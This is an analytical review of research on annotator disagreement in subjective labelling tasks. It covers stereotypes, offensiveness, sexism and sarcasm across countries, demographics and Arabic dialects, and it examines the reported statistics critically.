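### Stereotypes in countries that share a language

In *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) studied stereotypes in 20 languages. They used a language model to generate pairs of an identity and an attribute, such as "French" and "love protests". Annotators labelled each pair as a stereotype or not, or said they were unsure. For Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali, the researchers collected three labels per pair in each of two countries, so annotators in both countries saw the same wording and answer options.

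| Language | Pairs labelled in both countries | Country | At least one of three said "stereotype" | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,229 | Spain | 65.8% | 31.0% | 11.6% |
| | | Mexico | 89.6% | 35.2% | 9.6% |
| Portuguese | 1,138 | Portugal | 79.7% | 45.4% | 21.9% |
| | | Brazil | 98.0% | 74.5% | 27.7% |
| Bengali | 650 | India | 67.5% | 35.6% | 10.3% |
| | | Bangladesh | 97.5% | 87.5% | 44.3% |

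By majority vote, annotators in Bangladesh found stereotypes in more than twice as many pairs as Bengali speakers in India did. The difference in counts means the two majorities disagreed on at least 52% of the pairs. The minimum is 29% for Portugal and Brazil, and 4% for Spain and Mexico. Actual disagreement could be higher, because annotators in two countries can find the same number of stereotypes in different pairs.

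Some pairs suggest local knowledge. All three annotators in Mexico, but none in Spain, recognised "Guatemalan, indigenous" as a stereotype. To recognise it, an annotator may only need to know what other people say about Guatemalans, without believing it, so the task is partly a test of knowledge. Other differences are harder to explain. For example, three annotators in Portugal but none in Brazil recognised "Crimeans, thieves".

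Differences in how readily individual annotators call something a stereotype could account for much of the gap between countries. A rough calculation from the shares in the table puts alpha within each country at about 0.2 in Spain, Portugal and India, close to zero in Bangladesh, and slightly below zero in Mexico and Brazil. In the last three countries, annotators agreed about as often as they would have by chance. One person who calls nearly everything a stereotype could produce this result. In Mexico, nine-tenths of the pairs got a "stereotype" label from at least one annotator, but less than a tenth got it from all three. Bhutani and colleagues give no random-group baseline for comparison.

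Annotators also rated how offensive the attributes were. In Bangladesh, 2.8% of stereotypes had an average rating of at least "somewhat offensive", compared with 6.1% of the Bengali stereotypes in India. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because each country's figure covers its own list of stereotypes.

### Comparing the tasks

All of these studies gave the communities the same items, but they controlled other differences to varying degrees.

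| Study | Task | Same language for all groups? | Same recruitment for all groups? | Random-group baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belay and colleagues | Emotions about events | No, checked translations | Mostly Mechanical Turk, with local recruits where it had too few workers | No |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Emotions about art | Same pictures, three languages | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Emotions about art | Same pictures, three languages | Only for the new artworks | No |
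| Frenda and colleagues | Irony | Yes | Yes, apart from residence in India | Yes, in the later analysis |
| Bhutani and colleagues | Stereotypes | Yes, within each pair of countries | Yes, through a contractor | No |

Communities seem to disagree much more about the emotions that art evokes than about whether a meme is hateful. The lowest agreement in the meme study was 67%, between annotators from the United States and India. Given how often each group called memes hateful, chance alone would have produced 50%, so their agreement corrected for chance is about 0.34. Among the three language groups that labelled artworks, chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.088.

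That doesn't mean culture has four times as much influence on emotion, because people who share a language also disagree a great deal about art, and neither art study has a random-group baseline.

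## How much of the disagreement comes from communities and how much from individuals?

People within a country differ far more in how offensive they find online comments than countries differ on average. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), a study of 21 countries, Davani, Díaz and colleagues found that individual annotators accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, countries for 2.9% and larger regions for 0.7%. These percentages describe differences that hold across all comments, so two countries with the same average rating can still disagree sharply about particular comments.

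### The 21-country study

Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people from eight regions, with quotas for age and gender. They used a single online survey panel, which avoids the differences between platforms that complicated CREHate. Participants had to report a high level of English, so the samples represent English-speaking survey takers better than they represent whole populations.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset built from 4,554 English comments. Half were selected because their toxicity had probably divided earlier annotators, another 40% because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% because they expressed moral sentiments. Such comments probably provoke more disagreement than a random sample would.

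Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", scored here from 0 to 4. Five of the 40 were plainly inoffensive and served as attention checks. At least three people from each region rated every comment in the dataset. The table shows the two regions with the highest average ratings and the two with the lowest.

| Region | Average rating | Standard deviation |
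|---|---|---|
| Arab Culture | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Latin America | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Oceania | 0.80 | 1.19 |

Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The exceptions were Western Europe and North America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian Cultural Sphere, and the Sinosphere and Oceania. But a significant difference can be small when a study has this many ratings. The largest gap between regions, 0.39 points, is less than a third of the standard deviation within any of the four regions in the table. (Those standard deviations reflect differences between comments as well as between people.)

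Half of the annotators received a short definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own understanding. The regions differed significantly in both halves. The F statistic, which compares the variation between regions with what chance would produce, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it. The definition may have narrowed the regional differences a little, but chance could easily produce a drop this large. Röttger and colleagues also found that a brief definition did little to reduce disagreement.

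### The Chinese sample

The 176 Chinese annotators gave an average rating below 0.6, while the averages in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina were all above 1.2. Davani and colleagues suggest that Chinese norms about language or an unusual sample could explain the gap. About two-thirds of the Chinese annotators were between 30 and 50, compared with at most half in any other country. But age is probably not the main reason, because adjusting for it barely changed the differences between regions.

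Carelessness is another possibility. All five attention checks were inoffensive comments, so a person who chose the lowest rating every time would have passed. Annotators in the Sinosphere also chose "I do not understand this message" for only about 2% of comments, compared with 6% in North America, Oceania and Western Europe. That is surprising for people who were mostly reading a second language, though it doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

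Davani and colleagues still found regional differences when they left China out. Countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to give lower ratings, but this link was significant only without the Chinese data (p = 0.005, compared with 0.18 with them). Even in a study of 21 countries, a single odd sample can therefore determine whether a cultural explanation appears to work.

### How a multilevel model divides the variance

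The percentages for individuals, countries and regions come from a multilevel model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + comment + region + country + annotator + remainder

Suppose the overall average is 1.0 and an Egyptian annotator gives a comment a 2. The comment might add 0.8, because most people find it worse than average. The region might add 0.1 and Egypt another 0.2, because people there rate most comments slightly higher. This annotator might be lenient by Egyptian standards, which subtracts 0.9. That makes 1.2, and the remaining 0.8 covers the annotator's particular reaction to this comment and any mistake in the rating.

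The model can estimate these parts because several people rate each comment and each person rates many comments. If one annotator consistently rates comments higher than other people rate the same comments, that annotator's term goes up. If most annotators from a country do this, the country's term goes up instead. Each term's share is its variance divided by the total variance.

If the overall standard deviation is about 1.3 rating points, as the regional figures suggest, then annotators' personal baselines have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points around their country's average. Country and regional differences together have a standard deviation of only about 0.25 points.

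Besides personality, the individual share includes the effects of age, religion, city and any other community smaller than a country, unless the model has a separate term for them. It also includes differences in how people use the rating scale. Two people may be equally bothered by a comment, but one calls it "extremely offensive" while the other avoids the ends of the scale.

### Do moral concerns explain the individual differences?

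After rating the comments, annotators answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Davani and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables passes through a third. They found that two of the concerns, care (protecting people from emotional and physical harm) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation), accounted for a significant part of the link between region and ratings.

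They then split each person's care score into the national average and the person's distance from that average. People who scored one point above their national average on the five-point care scale gave ratings 0.14 points higher. A one-point difference in the national average was associated with ratings 0.27 points higher, but this was not significant (p = 0.087). For purity, both figures were 0.05, and again only the individual difference was significant.

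Davani and colleagues conclude that individuals' moral concerns matter more than those of their countries. The figures don't support this very well. The national estimate for care is larger than the individual one, and it is less certain mainly because the study covers only 21 countries but more than 4,000 people.

The care result also explains little of the variation between individuals. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, which would be large on a five-point scale, an effect of 0.14 would account for only about 1% of the total variance in ratings, compared with 3.6% for country and region together. These figures don't seem to support the paper's summary, which gives moral values "a far more important role" than geography. Individuals differ a great deal, but these moral scores don't explain most of those differences or settle whether the disagreements are about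 values.

### Differences that cancel out on average

Annotators from different countries can judge individual posts differently even when the country share is small. The table shows invented average ratings for four posts in two countries, on the same scale from 0 to 4.

| Post | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks a religious leader | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Jokes about a famous battle | 1.0 | 2.8 | −1.8 |
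| Uses a sexual swear word | 2.4 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| Imitates a regional accent | 0.8 | 2.2 | −1.4 |
| **Average** | **1.8** | **1.7** | **+0.1** |

Countries A and B differ by at least 1.4 points on every post but by only 0.1 on average. This is an item-by-community interaction, a difference between communities that appears only on some items or changes direction from item to item. A model with a single term for each country would show almost no difference between A and B. The large differences on each post would be included in the remainder, along with slips and personal reactions.

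The model Davani and colleagues describe has no separate term for this interaction. Individuals, countries and regions account for 43.1% of the variance in their study. The other 56.9% combines differences between comments with residual variance, and some of it could be cultural.

Opposite effects like these occur in real data. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, cited by Maurer and colleagues, more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. Averaging ratings across the two kinds of post could make political views look unimportant. Multi3Hate's results by topic also suggest that the gap between countries depends on the subject of a meme.

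D3CODE contains comments on which the regions split evenly. One complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Majorities in Arab Culture, Latin America, North America and Oceania labelled it offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. Another comment called Trump supporters defenders of a "child predator Christian". Majorities in Latin America, Oceania, the Indian Cultural Sphere and sub-Saharan Africa labelled it offensive, while majorities in Arab Culture and North America did not.

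These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Davani and colleagues picked them from thousands of comments for having the most disagreement between regions. A regional majority can also rest on only three people. If every region were evenly divided on a comment and chance decided each majority, the eight regions would split four to four 27% of the time.

Comparing agreement within and between regions over all the comments is more informative. Davani and colleagues did this with a method from *GRASP* that corrects for chance agreement. In six of the eight regions, annotators agreed significantly more with one another than with people elsewhere, but the differences were small. The largest relative gap was in sub-Saharan Africa, where agreement was 0.14 among the region's annotators and 0.10 between them and everyone else. In the Sinosphere, both figures were 0.09.

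Davani and colleagues also sorted the annotators into six groups with similar scores on a moral questionnaire. Members of one group agreed with one another more than with outsiders (0.18 against 0.12), but members of another agreed with one another less (0.07 against 0.10). Similar moral scores therefore did not reliably predict similar labels.

The random-group comparisons in CREHate and Multi3Hate also help gauge the size of the interaction, because they compare majority labels post by post, so opposite differences on different posts can't cancel out. National panels still disagreed only slightly more often than random panels did. Even if this understates the effect of country, large hidden differences between countries are unlikely to explain most of the ordinary disagreement in those datasets.

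### Which differences depend on the text?

Maurer and colleagues looked directly at how the characteristics of texts and annotators interact in four English datasets of harmful language. They measured features of each text, such as its length and number of slurs, and combined them with what the datasets recorded about each annotator. Because their models included hundreds of possible effects, many of which would look important by chance, they used a statistical technique that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. An effect "survived" if zero fell outside its 90% credible interval, the range with a 90% probability, under the model, of containing the true value.

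| Dataset | What survived |
|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 5 features of the text and 2 interactions between annotator and text |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 11 features of the text, 3 interactions between annotator and text, and 1 between age and political ideology |
| D3CODE, in both random halves of the annotators | Concern with care, and several interactions |
| A toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues, in all three samples tested | Whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment, and whether he or she wanted it removed |

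No demographic characteristic remained a predictor of ratings on its own in POPQUORN or Measuring Hate Speech, and none did in both halves of D3CODE. Interactions were more informative. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In D3CODE, women may have rated comments containing slurs about prostitution as more offensive than men did. Some country effects depended on other characteristics. In Egypt, for example, the effect depended on age and social status.

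In the dataset by Kumar and colleagues, the remaining attitudes explain less than they seem to, because people who want a comment removed will usually also call it toxic. The two questions therefore measure nearly the same thing.

An interaction can also arise from which annotators happened to label which items. In Measuring Hate Speech, Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to misspellings, slang and text in other scripts. Maurer and colleagues treat this result as an artefact because, when they read the comments, they found that more Hindu annotators happened to have received comments of this kind and tended to rate them as not hateful.

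To check how consistent the effects were, Maurer and colleagues randomly split D3CODE's annotators into two equal groups with similar backgrounds. Both groups had labelled the same comments under the same instructions, but only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. For example, the number of abusive words affected Egyptian annotators' ratings differently in one group but not in the other.

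Maurer and colleagues take this as a sign of variation within groups. The cutoff may also partly explain it, because a real effect close to the cutoff can meet it in one half and narrowly miss it in the other. The effects that didn't recur may therefore be real, but a developer would be unwise to rely on them. The technique is also strict by design, so the demographic characteristics it excluded may still have small effects.

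### POPQUORN and the number of people behind the ratings

Researchers who analyse the same dataset can disagree about whether demographics matter. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset that includes 13,036 offensiveness ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments. The 262 annotators came from a sample that matched the American population in sex, age and race. Black annotators gave higher ratings than other racial groups, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. There was no significant difference between men and women.

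Their model allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others. Maurer and colleagues reran the analysis both ways. The table shows some of the differences on POPQUORN's five-point scale.

| Comparison | Difference without annotator term | Standard error | Difference with annotator term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | +0.18 | 0.04 | +0.19 | 0.16 |
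| Hispanic and Asian annotators | −0.41 | 0.08 | −0.40 | 0.28 |
| White and Asian annotators | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Women and men | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.07 |

The estimated differences hardly changed, but their standard errors more than tripled, and no demographic effect remained statistically significant. The original model had treated 50 ratings from one person almost as if they came from 50 people. Judging by the change in the standard errors, the 13,036 ratings provide about as much information for comparing groups as one rating each from roughly 1,000 people.

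The corrected analysis doesn't show that the groups rate alike, because POPQUORN has too few people in most groups to tell. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which includes both no difference and a fairly large one.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic* (2025) describes a similar reversal in labels for tweets. Gender no longer had a significant effect once the model accounted for differences between individual annotators and between tweets.

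The same problem may affect the 25 pairs of regions in the study by Davani and colleagues. One pair, Arab Culture and Latin America, has averages that differ by only 0.06. With about 530 people per region and personal baselines that vary by 0.8 points, the standard error of that difference should be about 0.05, so chance could easily produce it. The gap of 0.39 between the highest and lowest regions is nearly eight standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

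### Can demographics predict a person's labels?

A real difference between groups can still be of little use for predicting what one member will do. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of research in which white annotators were, on average, more likely to label African American English as toxic. That doesn't mean every white annotator does so.

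Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics help a model predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators and compared three versions of a model:

- The baseline learned from each annotator's own labels.
- The demographic version also had a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation.
- The control had the same shared components but assigned annotators to groups at random.

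The demographic version did no better than the others. For women's labels, it scored 62.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight. The baseline scored 62.2 and the random version 62.4. The differences were not significant for any group.

Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have made demographics redundant. The models already had about 20 labels from the average annotator, which may reveal most of what age or gender could. They also discuss a 2022 model by Gordon and colleagues, which seemed to benefit from group information on data from the same source. Gordon and colleagues compared it with a model that predicted only one merged label per comment, so their result doesn't show that demographics add anything beyond a person's past labels.

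Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) answer the objection more directly in a later study, *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a language model on 147,297 labels from five tasks, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and an American part of DICES. They gave the model different information about the annotators and tested it both on new texts and on new annotators.

For new texts labeled by familiar annotators, age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat. An ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

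The reason seems to be that a combination of characteristics can identify a person. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can use that description to identify her and learn her personal labelling habits. Predictions improved most for annotators with a unique combination and hardly at all for those with a common one. A model that appears to have learned how a group labels may therefore have learned to recognise its individual members.

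Orlikowski and colleagues mention a conflicting 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotators' identification numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski's team doesn't know why the studies conflict, but suggests that the datasets or model design may be responsible.

Studies that compare groups' labels directly also reach different results. In 2022, Biester and colleagues found no significant differences between annotators of different genders on four tasks, while Goyal and colleagues found that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic. Both findings can hold if group membership matters mainly when a text concerns the group. A broad collection of comments would then show little difference between groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues suggest for their own toxicity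 data.

Even a well-established difference between groups may barely improve predictions. If country and region explain 3.6% of the variance in ratings, knowing both reduces the typical prediction error by less than 2%. The measure that Orlikowski and colleagues used could miss such a small gain because it counts only exact matches as correct.

Their two studies also used only American annotators, so they didn't test the effect of country. They are good evidence against guessing one American's labels from age, gender, race and education, but much weaker evidence on whether panels from Egypt and New Zealand would produce different datasets, because small differences between individuals can add up to a reliable difference between large groups.

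## What happens when annotators do not share the dialect or language of the text?

Two annotators may label a post differently because they judge it differently or because one of them has misunderstood it. In *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, Bergman and Diab (2022) mention a phrase that wishes someone good health in Lebanon or Syria but means "go to hell" in Morocco. A Moroccan annotator who labels the phrase hostile in a Lebanese post may have misunderstood it rather than judged it more strictly than a Lebanese annotator would.

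### Standard Arabic and the dialects

More than 400 million people speak Arabic. They learn Modern Standard Arabic at school and encounter it in the news and in official documents, but talk to one another in regional dialects, which also dominate social media. The dialects differ in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation, and none has a standard spelling. Bergman and Diab, who worked at Meta, compare the gap between Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic to the one between Spanish and Romanian. Many Arabic speakers understand Egyptian Arabic fairly well because it dominates Arabic-language media.

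Researchers who build datasets from several Arabic dialects commonly recruit native speakers and assign them texts at random. Social media companies have done something similar. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, drew on 14 interviews with moderators and with current and former employees of Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X. She found that moderators receive posts from any Arab country. North African posts can be especially hard for outsiders because the writers often mix in French or spell Arabic with Latin letters and numerals.

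### Agreement on strongly dialectal texts

In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) tested whether assigning texts to annotators at random, regardless of dialect, lowers agreement. They analysed 15 existing datasets that speakers of various dialects had labelled this way. A model scored each sentence from 0 (Standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal). They then sorted the sentences into ten bins by score and calculated how often all the annotators of a sentence in each bin chose the same label.

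In 12 of the 15 datasets, annotators judged offensiveness, sarcasm, sentiment or something similar. In eight of those 12, full agreement fell as the dialectness score rose, often by a large margin. The other three datasets asked annotators to name the dialect, and agreement was higher on strongly dialectal sentences, which contain more clues to the dialect. The 15 datasets come from only nine collections of texts, so they aren't 15 independent tests.

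Agreement fell most consistently on sentences that the majority had labelled inoffensive, neutral or not sarcastic. Keleg and colleagues suggest that annotators need to understand a whole sentence to rule out an insult, but can often spot one from a single word. One comment had a dialect score of 0.98, and three annotators all labelled it hate speech. It contained the Standard Arabic words for "you insect", so they could have agreed without understanding the rest. High agreement on offensive texts is therefore poor evidence that annotators understood them.

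The study doesn't show that unfamiliar dialects caused the decline, because the researchers didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke. People tend to use Standard Arabic for formal writing and dialect for personal writing, so strongly dialectal sentences may contain more teasing and jokes, which native speakers of the dialect could also disagree about.

### Familiar dialects in hate speech and sarcasm

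Bergman and Diab compared annotators whose backgrounds they knew. They sampled about 3,000 Facebook texts from each of ten Arab countries. Annotators living in Morocco had already labelled all of these texts as "delete" (hateful) or "ignore" (harmless). Experts from each country then labelled the texts from their own country.

The Morocco-based annotators matched the experts most often on Moroccan texts, at 87%. They were more lenient towards Moroccan texts than towards texts from any other country except Saudi Arabia. The researchers measured leniency using signal detection theory, which separates how much evidence people need before choosing "delete" from how well they tell hateful and harmless texts apart.

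Bergman and Diab suggest that people who know a dialect may recognise the sarcasm and idioms that make a post harmless, or may give members of their own community the benefit of the doubt. If the second explanation is right, native speakers are more forgiving but not more accurate. The 87% figure only weakly supports the first explanation, because the Moroccan texts may have been easier to label. Moroccan experts agreed with one another on 92% of texts and Egyptian experts on only 64%, so an outsider could hardly have matched the Egyptian experts 87% of the time. Having a panel from a second country label the same texts would have helped to separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

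Sarcasm allows a more direct test of understanding because writers can say whether they were being sarcastic. For *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) took 1,400 texts whose writers had labelled them as sarcastic or not, and collected five new labels for each from a pool of 22 annotators. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only when annotators find most of the sarcastic texts without flagging many others. Scores in bold are for annotators reading their own dialect.

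| Dialect of the text | Sarcastic texts | Egyptian speakers (11) | Levantine speakers (6) | Gulf speaker (1) | North African speakers (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 131 of 520 | **0.60** | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Levantine | 22 of 168 | 0.43 | **0.41** | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Gulf | 10 of 176 | 0.27 | 0.42 | **0.40** | 0.22 |
| North African | 21 of 54 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.60 | **0.74** |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators tend to do better on their own dialect or on ones they know. Their table supports this only weakly. On every dialect, at least one other group scored as high as the native speakers or higher, and Levantine speakers did so on all of the other three dialects. Egyptian and North African speakers did much worse than the Gulf speaker on Gulf texts, but that comparison depends on one person and ten sarcastic texts.

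The conclusion differs from the table partly because Abu Farha and Magdy also compare each group's scores across dialects. Egyptian speakers, for example, scored higher on Egyptian texts than on Gulf ones. But sarcasm was much rarer in the Gulf texts, which lowers F1 for everyone. Comparing different groups on the same texts avoids this problem.

### Disagreement among speakers of one dialect

If misunderstanding caused most of the disagreement, native speakers of a dialect should largely agree about texts written in it. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic from videos on subjects such as marriage, work and women's dress. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. Each annotator had to be a citizen of the relevant country who was born there and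 still lived there.

These annotators still split two to one on 34.1% of comments.

| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on which the three annotators split | 37.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Lowest share that one annotator called sexist | 36.7% | 32.4% | 33.2% |
| Highest share that one annotator called sexist | 49.2% | 36.2% | 55.3% |
| Spread, in percentage points | 12.5 | 3.8 | 22.1 |

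Carelessness explains little of this disagreement. The annotators were at least 95.3% accurate on hidden test comments with clear answers. When they labeled 96 comments a second time, they gave the same label 93.4% of the time on average. If slips were equally likely on every comment, that rate implies that about 3.4% of labels were slips. Without slips, the annotators would still have disagreed on about 28% of comments.

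The spreads suggest that the Moroccan and Egyptian annotators disagreed in different ways. The strictest and most lenient Moroccan annotators must have disagreed on at least 22.1% of comments, nearly two-thirds of those that divided the Moroccan group. They may have ranked the comments similarly but used different thresholds for calling one sexist. The three Egyptians called almost the same share of comments sexist but split on 29.5% of comments, so they mostly disagreed about which ones were sexist.

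Two of the three Saudi annotators labeled a comment sexist that only assigned roles, saying that a wife's duty is to obey and raise the children. The third presumably understood the words but didn't think they were sexist.

The share of split comments would probably be lower in a random sample, because Bazaid and Zubiaga included extra comments that a language model had flagged as sexist. Three people also can't represent a country. But the study is good evidence that sharing a dialect doesn't make annotators agree on a subjective task.

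Bazaid and Zubiaga applied the dialect score used by Keleg and colleagues to 1,347 of their own comments and found no significant link between dialectness and disagreement within any of the three dialects (correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09). If strongly dialectal texts were naturally more divisive, annotators who shared the dialect should also have disagreed more about them. The result therefore favours unfamiliarity with the dialect as the cause of the disagreement Keleg and colleagues found.

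The test could have missed a modest effect, however. If full agreement fell from 70% on Standard Arabic to 50% on fully dialectal comments, with scores spread evenly in between, the correlation for individual comments would be only about 0.12. The observed correlations are evidence against a fall that large, but not against a smaller one.

### African American English

Dialect also affects how people and models label English. African American English is a group of dialects that many Black Americans and some other Americans speak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two studies from 2019. In one, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. In the other, Davidson,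 Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all five.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found no significant difference between white and Black annotators in how offensive they rated five harmless posts in African American English. The study asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, including these five, to test whether white annotators misread the dialect. One of the five advised readers to drop unhelpful people and "save that space for somebody who'll benefit from u". The researchers had expected white annotators to find these posts more offensive than Black annotators did.

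The estimated gap was 0.14 standard deviations. Because only about 83 of the annotators were Black, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so the true gap could be moderate. The researchers recorded annotators' race but not whether they spoke the dialect, and many Black Americans don't speak it.

Maurer and colleagues cite the finding that conservative annotators tended to rate African American English as more toxic. This appeared most clearly in Sap and colleagues' second experiment, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, 270 of them in the dialect. Sap and colleagues suggest that some annotators associated the dialect with Black speakers and reacted to that. If so, the problem is partly the annotators' attitudes, and explaining the vocabulary wouldn't fully solve it.

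Later research has compared insiders and outsiders directly. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of 875 tweets, annotators from the community generally saw more emotion than outsiders did, except that outsiders saw more disgust in tweets that used the dialect heavily. *ModelCitizens* (2025) covers content about various groups, regardless of the writers' dialect. Outsiders rated content targeting Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did, but rated content targeting Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did. Outsiders therefore don't always err in the same direction, so a developer can't correct their labels by making them all more lenient.

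### Annotators working in a second language

There is less evidence about annotators who read a language they learned later in life. Abu Farha and Magdy cite a 2020 study by Oprea and Magdy in which age, country and being a native English speaker significantly affected how well people understood sarcasm. Elswah concludes that employing non-native annotators makes automated moderation of North African Arabic less accurate. She bases this on interviews and discussions with specialists, not on a comparison of labels.

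Training may help, though the evidence is thin. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) includes comments from four annotators who labelled tweets in African American English. Two worked without detailed criteria and rated their confidence in their labels at 2 and 3 out of 5. One of them found much of the dialect hard to understand. The other two spent five hours learning the criteria and rated their confidence at 4.5 and 4, but at least one of them had already studied the dialect. The ratings also measure the annotators' confidence, not the accuracy of their labels.

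Annotators may not notice what they have missed. This could be why annotators from the Sinosphere in Davani and colleagues' study so rarely marked English comments as incomprehensible. Bergman and Diab therefore recommend testing annotators' knowledge of a dialect and its local context instead of relying on annotators to assess themselves. They warn that many ready-made Arabic tests cover only Standard Arabic, so an annotator could pass one and still misread a Moroccan insult.

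### Palestinian Arabic on Meta's platforms

Mislabelled posts can have serious consequences when a company uses the labels to moderate speech. After violence broke out in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Meta's Oversight Board asked for an independent review of how the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user (BSR, 2022).

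The report lists two possible causes related to dialect. Meta may not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the particular dialect, and its automatic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic. Meta trained the classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so if reviewers misread Palestinian posts, the classifiers would learn to repeat those mistakes on posts no reviewer had seen.

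BSR couldn't establish how much dialect mattered. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, its rules on terrorist organisations affected Palestinians more, and its caseload rose up to tenfold on the busiest days. BSR also had no data on how many posts in each language broke the rules. It found unintentional bias but no evidence of intentional bias. Keleg and colleagues cite the report as showing that mismatched reviewers contributed to unjust moderation, which is a stronger claim than BSR made.

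BSR recommended that Meta improve how it distributes Arabic posts to moderators by dialect and region. In November 2024, the company launched a system that detects a post's dialect and prioritizes moderators likely to understand it. Meta (2025) expects the system to reduce errors, but its final update on the review gives no error rates from before or after the launch.

### Routing texts to native speakers

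Sending each text to people who know its dialect is called routing. Keleg and colleagues recommend concentrating on the texts that need it most:

1. A model scores how dialectal each text is.
2. Any Arabic speaker can label the texts with low scores.
3. For texts with high scores, a second model identifies the dialect.
4. Native speakers of that dialect label those texts.

This could save a lot of money. In four of the nine collections that Keleg and colleagues analysed, 57–63% of texts scored below 0.1 and so probably needed no special treatment. Strongly dialectal texts should also be the easiest to route, because they contain the most clues to their origin.

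Texts in the middle of the scale are harder because readers can tell that they aren't in Standard Arabic but often disagree about which dialect they're in, and some sentences are natural in several dialects. A low score doesn't guarantee that outsiders will understand a text. The score measures distance from Standard Arabic, so a post in Standard Arabic about a local politician could score 0 and still confuse readers abroad.

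Location is a poor guide to dialect. When Bergman and Diab sorted Facebook posts mainly by internet address, experts found that 74% of the Arabic posts in the Saudi sample weren't Saudi, perhaps because so many migrants live in Saudi Arabia. Bazaid and Zubiaga chose videos whose main speakers used the right dialect, but still discarded about a tenth of the comments because annotators didn't confirm the dialect.

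Annotators can catch some of these errors if they can pass a text on to someone else, as Bergman and Diab recommend. They will miss others because they don't always recognize that a text is in another dialect. In Abu Farha and Magdy's study, Egyptian speakers identified more than half of the texts in every other dialect as Egyptian.

Native speakers can also be hard to find. Abu Farha and Magdy opened their task to all native Arabic speakers on a crowd platform and got 11 Egyptians but only one person from the Gulf. The problem gets worse as the groups get narrower. Bergman and Diab describe six broad groups of dialects, but Algerian is often unintelligible to speakers of Moroccan and Tunisian, which belong to the same group. They see no natural place to stop dividing, and advise developers who can't afford good annotation for every dialect to cover fewer of them.

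Routing texts to annotators who speak the dialect can reduce misunderstandings, but if the groups are small, it can also make the labels less representative of the dialect's speakers. The Moroccan majority label for sexism, for example, depends on three people, one of whom might be unusually strict or lenient.

Matching annotators to texts in their own dialect makes communities harder to compare. Moroccan annotators called more comments sexist than Egyptian annotators did, but the two groups read different comments, so the difference could come from either the comments or the people. Having every group label the same texts avoids this problem, but then many annotators must read an unfamiliar dialect.

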